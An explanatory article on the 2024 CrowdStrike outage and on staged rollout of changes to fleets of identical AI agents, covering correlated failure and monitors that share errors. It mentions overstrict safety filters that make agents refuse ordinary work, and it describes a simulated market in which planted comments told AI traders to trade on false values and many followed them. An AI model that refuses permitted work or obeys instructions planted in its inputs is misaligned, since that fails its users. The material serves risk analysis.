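# Simultaneous fleet-wide software updates: the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the release of changes to identical AI agents

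## What happened in the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage was a worldwide computer failure that began on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty configuration file to the copies of its software running on Microsoft Windows, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and some emergency call centres stopped working. The file was a routine update, not an attack, and it went to every customer at once. CrowdStrike released ten or twelve such updates on an ordinary day.

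Anyone who can change many identical systems at once runs a version of this risk, and that now includes companies that operate AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, rather than only answering questions. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent. It consists of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the memory, the caching and the default settings. Many copies of an agent can share one model and one harness, so an edit to either can change what all of them do. Software engineers were working on how to release such changes long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

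A fleet is all the running copies of a product that receive the same updates, such as laptops, cars or agents. In a staged rollout, the vendor releases a change to successively larger parts of the fleet, called rings, and checks the results before each expansion. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, an analysis of the incident for software engineers, gives a sample schedule of 10, 50 and then 100 percent of users in New Zealand, a small market, followed by 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of users worldwide. The canary is the first small group to have the change in real use, and the vendor compares it with a group that has not received the change. Bake time is the wait in one ring before the change goes to the next, and a rollback returns the fleet to the previous version. A latent fault is an installed defect that does nothing until a particular input, date or setting triggers it, and CrowdStrike's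 customers had had one on their computers since February.

### Two ways to change the same machine

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack and block what it detects. (The company also calls the sensor an "agent", an older use of the word that is unrelated to AI agents.) Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended this design before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in September 2024 (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). He argued that a security program needs the kernel to see everything on the machine, stop threats, and keep intruders from switching it off. He also agreed that an error in an ordinary application stops only that application, while an error in the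 kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had two ways of changing a sensor and handled them very differently. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, describes both. One was the sensor release, which contained new code. CrowdStrike tested each release, ran it on its own computers (engineers call this dogfooding), gave it to early adopters, and only then offered it to everyone. Customers could keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind.

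The other route carried Rapid Response Content, patterns describing newly observed attacks. It came in configuration files called channel files and needed no new code. A program called the Content Validator checked each file against a specification, and CrowdStrike then released it. Meyers told the subcommittee that these updates went "to all customers in one session". He said the company had not treated them as code "because they were strictly configuration information". Customers that kept their sensors a version behind therefore had no corresponding way to delay the content.

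### The twenty-first field

To recognise a kind of attack, the sensor needs a template, which is part of its code and lists the fields that CrowdStrike's detection engineers may use. A channel file supplies one or more instances of the template, with a pattern in each field. A pattern can be specific or a wildcard, which matches anything. A component of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the patterns with activity on the machine.

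Version 7.11 of the sensor became generally available on 28 February 2024. It included a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the data for comparison supplied only 20 values.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this mismatch got through testing and validation. During development the company ran twelve automated test cases on hand-picked data, and every instance had a wildcard in the 21st field. Because a wildcard accepts any value, the interpreter did not have to inspect the 21st one, and the tests passed. On 5 March engineers stress-tested the template with an instance that matched every possible value in every field. They wanted a broad test to expose bad interactions with the rest of the system, but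 matching everything also kept the test from revealing the mismatch. The Content Validator missed it too, because its logic was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike then released a first instance to production on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, but each had a wildcard in the last field, so none tested the field involved in the outage. In its preliminary review, the company listed these successes among its reasons for trusting the next release.

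On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more instances, aimed at malicious pipes that its analysts had recently seen in attacks. One of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field. What followed on each machine took a fraction of a second:

1. Windows notified CrowdStrike's kernel driver that a program had created a named pipe.
2. The driver gathered the relevant data into a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one value.
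3. The interpreter, following the new channel file, went to fetch the 21st entry. It had no check on the length of the list, so it picked up whatever lay in memory just past the end.
4. It used that leftover number as an address and tried to read from it. The address was not valid, and Windows halted with the blue error screen.

Programmers call step 3 an out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from bad content, but the sensor could not recover from an invalid read inside the kernel.

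The update file followed the template's official definition, but it triggered a mistake that had been in the sensor for nearly five months. The definition included a value that the sensor never collected, and the file contained a pattern for that value. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) is slightly misleading because it describes a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that "provided 21 input fields", which sounds as if the file had one item too many.

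### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), posted the next day, defines the exposed machines as those running Windows with sensor version 7.11 or later that downloaded the file between those times. Computers that came online afterwards were safe, as were Macs and Linux machines, which do not use that channel file.

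Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but did not help those that had already crashed. The sensor writes its channel files to disk, and its driver loads early in start-up, before malicious software can run. A crashed machine that restarted would therefore load the driver, read the same file and crash again at the next named-pipe notification. CrowdStrike could not correct these machines over the network, as it usually would, because that requires a working sensor.

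So administrators had to repair each computer by hand. They started it in Windows' safe mode or recovery environment, opened the CrowdStrike folder, deleted any file whose name began with "C-00000291", and restarted. Few ordinary employees could do this, and some did not have the rights to delete the file. Gergely describes a photograph from one IT administrator who had 120 of 2,000 laptops to fix in a weekend. Within a day, Microsoft and an independent developer had each released a tool that ran from a USB stick and shortened the work, though someone still had to plug it into each machine.

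On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair that didn't require anyone to visit the affected computers, and Meyers testified that most of the recovery came after it. By the afternoon of 29 July, Pacific time, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete.

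### The damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* gives the figure of 8.5 million affected machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft says so small a share caused so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers are enterprises that run many critical services. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, the written statement for the House hearing, Meyers (2024) says CrowdStrike's customers include 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 US states.

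The outage disrupted air travel most visibly. Delta, American, United, Allegiant and Spirit all grounded flights in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Travel Disruptions and DOT Aviation Consumer Protection Rules* (2024). DW's *CrowdStrike outage*, written while airlines were still restarting, cites a count by the analytics company Cirium of more than 5,000 cancellations out of more than 110,000 scheduled flights. Delta took far longer than a day to recover and eventually cancelled about 7,000 flights alone, Fortune (2024) reported. Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* reports that the outage also affected the ports of Rotterdam and Gdansk and card terminals in London taxis, took the broadcaster Sky News off the air, and closed US Social Security offices for a day.

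Hospitals are the only sector for which researchers have tried to measure the disruption from outside. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used an existing system that probed hospitals' public internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. The researchers found disruptions on 19 July at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They identified 1,098 affected services and judged 239 of them directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans and health records. More than half of the affected services had no clinical relevance or could not be classified. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

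A CrowdStrike spokesperson, quoted in Becker's article *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed, and had not allowed for an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud at about the same time. The objection partly weakens the figure of 759 hospitals, since these data can't be used to tell how many went down for some other reason. It explains the size of the increase less well. The researchers counted 128 failures that day in the interfaces hospitals use to share health records, one of the study's two measures, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before. Tully and colleagues claim only an association, and they did not measure harm to patients.

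The most quoted estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion. It comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. The sum covers direct losses to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so it leaves out smaller firms, governments and nearly every business outside the United States. Parametrix found losses at 125 companies, very unevenly spread:

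| Fortune 500 sector | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.938 billion |
| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |

Parametrix published these numbers five days after the outage, and its airline figure looks doubtful. Delta later reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in costs. These amounts are not quite comparable to Parametrix's direct loss, but together they come to almost two-thirds of its estimate for all six airlines. Either Delta's losses were unusually large or the estimate was too low.

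Little of this loss was insured. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover 10 to 20 percent of it. CIO Dive reported that CyberCube, a firm that analyses cyber risk, estimated insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. According to Gorelick (2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected the victims to bear most of the loss.

### What a canary would have caught

A canary release would almost certainly have caught the July file. Any exposed machine would crash at its next named-pipe notification, and Windows programs routinely use named pipes. CrowdStrike has not published the share of receiving machines that crashed, and its first technical note called them only "susceptible to a system crash", so this conclusion rests on the mechanism and on the millions of failures caused by a file that was in circulation for 78 minutes. If the failure rate was as high as this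 evidence suggests, a canary group of a few dozen machines would have been enough to reveal the fault.

The canary machines would have had to be Windows computers running version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor. John Marcato, a technology executive quoted by Communications of the ACM, recommends starting with a "small and varied distribution of systems", and the variety matters as much as the small size. Someone would also have had to watch for machines that stopped reporting, since a computer that has crashed this way cannot report its own failure. The canary machines would still have needed repair by hand, but fewer machines would have crashed.

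The sensor release that carried the February fault did go through a staged rollout. CrowdStrike released new sensor versions to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then generally, and customers could choose to stay on an older version. Version 7.11 caused no trouble at any stage because no channel file that could trigger the fault existed yet. Until one did, the chance of failure on each machine was zero, so a canary group ten times larger or a longer wait between stages would not have found the fault. It was on customers' machines for 142 days, longer than any vendor would wait, without causing a failure.

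Mark Green, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that he thought staggered release "would have prevented what happened". He was very probably right about the outage. The fault would still have been on every machine with the new sensor on 19 July, but it would have been discovered when the canary machines crashed, with little damage. This was possible only because the trigger was itself an update, which CrowdStrike could send to a few machines first. If the trigger had been a calendar date, every machine would have reached it together, regardless of when each had received the software.

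Finding the fault in February required a different kind of check. It would have been enough to compare the number of fields (21) with the number of values (20) when the sensor was built, or to run a single test with a specific pattern in the last field.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, dated 6 August, lists six weaknesses and a remedy for each. The first five concern the fault and the checks that missed it, and only the last concerns how content reached customers.

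| Weakness | Remedy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields in a template with the number of values the sensor supplied | Automatic comparison when engineers build the sensor; the named-pipe code now supplies all 21 values | Comparison in use from 27 July; corrected code due by 9 August |
| The interpreter could read past the end of its list | A check on the length of the list | Written on 25 July; due on customers' machines by 9 August |
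| Tests had only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests with a specific pattern in every field, for every template | Done by 6 August |
| The Content Validator assumed 21 values | New checks that reject patterns for values the sensor does not supply | Due by 19 August |
| Engineers stress-tested a template once and did not repeat the test for later instances | Tests of every new instance | Done by 6 August |
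| Content went to all customers together | Canary, successive rings and bake time; customer control over when and where content arrives | In place by 6 August, with finer controls to follow |

The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and its release process.

Meyers described the new arrangement to the House subcommittee as a set of concentric rings. Content goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines. Customers can then put some systems in an early-adopter group, have others wait for general availability, and delay the content further or refuse it altogether on their most sensitive machines. He said that CrowdStrike could not override those choices in an emergency. He also warned that customers who wait lack the latest information about threats in the meantime, and said that the company would keep issuing updates as often as it needed to.

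Meyers said that CrowdStrike now treats content as code, which he did not believe to be an industry standard. That may be true of security companies, but it was ordinary good practice elsewhere well before 2024. Gergely quotes a former engineer at Twitch, an Amazon company, who recalled that Amazon's deployment system sent configuration changes through the same staged pipeline as code. Security vendors also had reason to know the danger. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that Symantec had crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then built an automatic return to a working state, began releasing updates incrementally and took code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike may also have had a warning of its own in April 2024. The evidence is one person's detailed account, in an online comment that Gergely reproduces. The commenter, who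 worked at a civic technology lab, said that a CrowdStrike update had crashed all of the lab's Linux servers that month, and that the company later admitted it had not tested their configuration.

The nearest precedent is the update that the antivirus company McAfee released on 21 April 2010. Its virus definitions wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows program, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus software removed or quarantined the program, and the machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the update was content rather than code, and technicians often had to repair the machines one at a time. But McAfee's faulty definition caused the harm without any dormant error in the installed software. A canary that included Windows XP machines with Service Pack 3 would have exposed the problem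 fully on the first day.

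## Why identical agents fail together, and how far the comparison holds

The McAfee and CrowdStrike updates did so much damage because each delivered the same file to a great many machines running the same software. A fleet of AI agents with one model and one harness is similarly exposed, and agents at different companies may depend on the same model too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI, puts the number of major models that people consult in practice at about three to five. A change for the worse in one of these models would be a common shock, a single cause that makes many members of a fleet fail together.

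Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents that run on similar large language models (LLMs) are vulnerable to the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), citing Hammond and colleagues (2025) among others, describes three ways a homogeneous population can fail: the agents may all react at once to the same information, pass shared errors through a network, or check one another poorly. An update can set off any of these failures, but so can a news story that every agent reads.

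### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each agent in a fleet of a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the operator can expect 1,000 failures a day with a standard deviation of about 32, so the daily number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. The operator can easily plan for this by having enough staff to deal with 1,100 failures a day and letting the other agents take over the work in the meantime.

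Now suppose that all the failures have one cause, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes every agent fail. Each agent still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still 1,000 failures a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 no agent fails, and on the remaining day all million do. The standard deviation is about 31,600, a thousand times larger than before. Measuring the failure rate of a single agent would not reveal which of the two fleets it belonged to.

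Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let s² be the variance of one agent's result, N the number of agents, and ρ (rho) the average correlation between the results of two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the fleet's average result is then

(1 − ρ)s²/N + ρs²

The formula follows from the variance of the total, which is the sum of N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρs². Dividing this sum by N² gives the variance of the average. The variances then contribute s²/N, while the covariances contribute nearly ρs², because there are almost N² of them. A larger fleet therefore reduces the variance that comes from individual bad luck, but not the variance that comes from a cause all the agents share.

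In the example s² is about 0.001, and a weak correlation is enough to swamp the independent part:

| Average correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | about 3,160 |
| 0.1 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | about 31,600 |

An update can produce correlations like these without breaking every copy. Suppose that 99 updates in 100 are harmless and the other one makes each agent fail with a probability of 10 percent, depending on what it is doing. Averaged over updates, an agent's chance of failing is again 1 in 1,000. After a bad update about 100,000 agents fail, and after any other update none do, which gives a correlation of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of nearly 10,000. Even if agents fail independently of one another after a bad update, their failures are correlated across updates because the bad update raises every agent's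 failure rate at the same time.

### Evidence from simulated markets

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ between different AI models in a trading task. It split each trade into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and a remainder. For example, a trader that sees a true value of $120 and a price of $100 has a good reason to buy, and the corrective part reflects that reason. The remainder reflects everything else, such as recent trends or market commentary. Remainders cancel out across the market unless they are correlated between traders.

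Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, removed the corrective part by regression, and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. In a regression, capability and shared provider together accounted for 47 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by a rating based on people's preferences, and 58 percent when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28). Ross and colleagues calculated that averaging the remainders of even an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model.

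These 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six data points, but an ordinary significance test treats them as independent. The result on providers is weaker still. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven has only three pairs with a shared provider, and a comparison based on three pairs could easily miss a real effect. The panel also compared different models, whereas a fleet consists of copies of the same one.

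Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for a single asset. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each run combined traders that all used one model with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. With sound information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the true value for all three models. When the only traders besides the market maker were AI, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value.

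In another version, every AI trader received eight comments per round, all of which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told it to trade on a lower figure. The error now grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times its level in a market with only noise traders. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

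So the same similarity helped in one market and did harm in the other. Updates are like this too, since a good one improves the whole fleet at once. But the experiment's design nearly guaranteed the harmful result, because the false comments reached every trader and included an instruction, which many traders followed. The experiment shows that models are susceptible to this, but not how often it would happen. Each condition had only three or five runs. Every market contained a single model, so there is no mixed market for comparison, and the researchers did not vary the number of traders to test the formula's prediction about N. They also say that the results may not carry over from simulated finance to other domains.

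The false comments also show a limit of staged release. They reached the traders as input, without any change to the model or the harness. Even if an operator had divided the traders into rings, every ring would have read the same comments in the same round.

### The floor under the risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze what happens when a whole fleet shares a cause of failure. Both are Federal Reserve economists, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their typical examples of a common shock are a bad model update and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safety training) that works on every copy. Their model treats an accidental bad update like any other common shock, whose size is the harm the update does to an agent and whose probability is the chance of releasing it.

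They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. In their main example, the shock strikes in 3 percent of episodes and does 1 unit of harm to each agent. Unrelated mistakes add an average of 0.15 units per agent, so the average harm is 0.18. The expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5 percent of episodes. In a large fleet, the unrelated mistakes average out to about 0.15 in every episode, so the worst episodes are the ones with the shock, which make up three-fifths of that 5 percent. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75. Adding more agents does not change this, and a simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

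Nagaraj and Lee's firmest conclusion concerns harm that cannot be undone, such as a completed payment or a leaked record. They prove that the only two measures that lower the floor for such harm are prevention, which puts the harmful action partly or wholly out of the agents' reach, and exposing less of the fleet to the shared cause. Halving the exposed part lowers the floor exactly as much as halving the extra chance that an exposed agent does harm. Monitoring does not lower the floor. If agents can message one another, restricting who may message whom is a further measure.

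The result about monitoring follows directly from the model's assumption that detection comes only after the irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee also count a settlement delay or a confirmation step as prevention, although both work by giving someone time to notice a mistake. In their abstract, they extend the claim beyond the theorem to system-wide risk in general. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to that broader claim, because detecting the problem and withdrawing the file protected every machine that had not yet downloaded it.

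The formula also shows what a staged rollout can achieve. In the example for irreversible harm, an exposed agent has a 0.5 probability of doing harm if the shock strikes and 0.01 otherwise. If the whole fleet is exposed, the floor is 0.304. If only 1 percent of the fleet has the update when it goes wrong, the same formula gives 0.013. Monitoring then becomes very valuable because it can stop the update from reaching the other 99 percent, though it can't undo the harm in the first 1 percent. This benefit depends on the shock arriving with the update and becoming apparent before the next ring gets it. If a latent fault has already reached every agent, the whole fleet is exposed.

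Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration. They did not calibrate any of them to a real deployment, and they call that calibration the central open problem. The monograph therefore gives good reasons to expect a floor, but no way yet to determine how high it is.

### Where agents differ from sensors

The CrowdStrike sensors that failed all failed in the same way. Copies of an agent behave less uniformly, because they have different users, documents and histories, and because models usually choose their words partly at random. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) makes a similar point about ordinary computers. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and networks. The Storm worm, a self-spreading malicious program, infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims.

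*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely copies of a model fail together. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.70. It fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, rose from 0.3 to 1.0. So copies don't always fail together even on identical questions, and copies with different tasks should do so less. But even a correlation a hundredth as large would cause trouble in a fleet of a million.

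A crash is also easy to notice, whereas an agent with a bad update may keep answering customers and filing documents slightly wrong. Operators often use a second agent to check the first, but this works badly if both run on the same model. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that correlated failure can look exactly like agreement, with every agent confident of the same wrong answer. It suggests that operators treat unanimity on ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. Nagaraj and Lee find that the same floor applies to monitors. If the errors of several monitors have a correlation of r, combining any number of them can't bring the variance below r times that of one monitor, so a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing.

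A bad update to agents may therefore do less harm per hour than CrowdStrike's did but continue for much longer. Repair should be easier, at least when the operator runs the agents on its own servers, because the operator can restore the previous model or harness without repairing machines by hand. Every copy then uses the restored version from its next task. However, this does not undo emails or payments the agents have already sent.

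Uniformity makes a fleet dangerous to update all at once, but it also makes the fleet comparatively easy to test in stages, because canaries are more informative. If all copies respond to a change in the same way, testing a few shows how the rest would respond. The more the copies differ in their users, tools and tasks, the more of them a canary has to include, and it may still miss a fault that occurs only with a rare combination of these.

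### What a second model or vendor buys

An operator could also make its fleet permanently less uniform by running two models or buying from two vendors. Security specialists debated the same remedy in 2003, when Microsoft dominated personal computing and worms were spreading quickly between Windows machines. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that redundancy, such as keeping spare machines, protects well against random faults, but that protection against an attack that can reach every machine with the same weakness requires diversity, meaning computers of different kinds. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case against the company.

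Geer and Aucsmith then debated the question in a security magazine (*Monoculture*, 2003). Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. Organisations standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their systems, and with several platforms they would have to develop their own applications separately for each. Airlines also standardise, he wrote, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

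Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. By 2010 he thought that a single system locked down by experts was far more secure than two systems run by people who knew each less well. He also thought that two versions were little better than one, since South American potatoes are protected by having hundreds of varieties, and that a mixed network was open to attacks on any of its parts. He still called monoculture dangerous, but considered it more important to protect the systems already in use. *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), a comment from the security research firm Securosis, added that much of the original case had rested on Microsoft's poor security, which had since improved. Better security makes a common shock less likely, but does not reduce its size if it happens.

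Splitting a million agents equally between two vendors cuts the chance of losing the whole fleet from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, if each vendor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing an update that disables every agent receiving it. The chance of losing at least half the fleet nearly doubles, to about 2 in 1,000, and the standard deviation of the number of agents lost falls only from 31,600 to 22,300. The split is a clear gain if the unaffected half can take over the work, as it might in a call centre. But if a bad update could make agents leak customers' data, using two vendors adds another way for a leak to happen.

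The calculation assumes that the vendors fail independently. This is reasonable for faulty updates, because a vendor's file normally goes only to its own customers. It is much less safe for errors of judgement, which different models can share without sharing an update. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, so a count of providers may overstate how diverse a system is. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

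To estimate the value of adding a second model, Begin and colleagues calculated how many independent forecasters would be as informative as N correlated ones. The number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), a rearrangement of the variance formula. Across four families of small models, copies of the same model had an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.68, so ten copies were as informative as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more copies of one model helped very little, as even 40 copies of Llama were equivalent to less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

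Begin and colleagues also found an easier way to lower the correlation. When they gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, it fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. An operator could do this in the harness. Some of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer people or other models have preferred. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Most of the other models were far smaller, and all the questions were two-choice questions about common misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the correlations.

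This is compatible with what Ross and colleagues found about providers, because the two studies made different comparisons. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models, while Ross and colleagues tested whether two different models are more alike if they come from the same company. Adding a second model seems to reduce shared errors, but it is unclear whether buying it from another company helps. The choice of company matters much more for protection against a bad release, because two models from one company may receive their updates through the same process. Using different models, even from different companies, may not be enough if the agents interact. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress, but Nagaraj and Lee assumed that tendency and have not observed it.

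These precautions cost money. A second model, for example, requires its own prompts, tests and canary, and staff who understand it. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), argue that the market discourages cheaper precautions too, such as staged release. Staged release takes engineers' time, and a company that skips it pays only a fraction of the cost when something goes wrong.

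A staged rollout gives a fleet temporary diversity and is easier than adding a second vendor. During the rollout, part of the fleet runs the new version and the rest runs the old one, so a fault in the change itself can't disable both parts. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, which makes this easy for the operator but also means they share any latent fault that existed before the change.

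## Listing everything that can change an agent's behaviour

In July 2024, CrowdStrike had a staged rollout for its sensor's code, but the file that crashed its customers' machines went out through a separate channel. A channel is any route by which a change can reach agents that are already running. A staged rollout protects only against changes that go through it, so an operator has to start by listing every channel. For each one, the operator needs to know who can make a change, how fast it spreads and whether anyone checks it on the way. An AI agent has many channels, and several of them don't look like software updates.

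### The channels of an agent fleet

The most obvious way to change an agent's behaviour is to change its model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Only the model's developer can do this, unless the operator runs its own copy. Developers usually test new weights for a long time and release them under a new name, so that customers can switch when they like. But sometimes a developer replaces the weights without changing the name, as OpenAI did with its 2025 GPT-4o update, and every user of that name then gets the new behaviour within hours or days.

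Serving code is the software that runs the model on the host's computers. A fault in this code can make answers worse without any change to the weights, as several faults did in 2025 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The host normally releases serving code in stages, but its customers can't see when a release is under way. The host also controls the safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It may tighten a filter within minutes of learning about a new jailbreak, for the same reason that CrowdStrike hurried out its attack patterns. If the new filter is too strict, agents everywhere start refusing ordinary work.

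Routing rules decide which model handles each request. An operator might send easy questions to a cheap model, or send everything there at busy times, and a single edit to a rule can change the model for much of the fleet at once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes subtasks to a smaller model more often than users expect, and that this shows only in detailed logs. One user pointed out that a drop in quality that a person at the keyboard would notice may stay hidden for another three tasks in an automated pipeline.

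Whoever maintains the harness controls four more channels. The system prompt is plain text, and an edit can take effect in the next conversation. Such edits look harmless, so maintainers may be tempted to let them skip the release process for code. Default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, apply to everyone who has not chosen a setting. Context and cache handling determines how much of the earlier conversation the model still receives. It generally changes with the harness's code, so it gets the same staging as that code. Tool definitions describe to the model what each tool does and what input it needs. If another company runs the tool, that company can change the tool or its description at any time, without a release by the operator.

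Shared data includes price lists, policy documents and search indexes. The people who edit these may not work on software, and their edits often reach every agent in seconds. Operators seldom release these edits in stages, partly because two customers shouldn't see different prices. Memory consists of notes that an agent keeps from one conversation to the next. A note about one customer affects only that customer, but if all copies read the same notes, any agent that writes one changes the whole fleet.

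### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, and later said that it had made some changes for the users' benefit. On 23 April, Anthropic published a full explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. The API, through which other companies' software uses the models directly, was unaffected.

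Anthropic made the earliest change on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It had set the default to high in February, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort, and a message in the product explained the reasons for the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change. Anthropic had known about the loss of intelligence from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

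The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and drops them after a period of inactivity. Resuming a session after more than an hour therefore meant processing the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. The bug caused the program to delete it again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working but repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also caused requests to keep missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some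 users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

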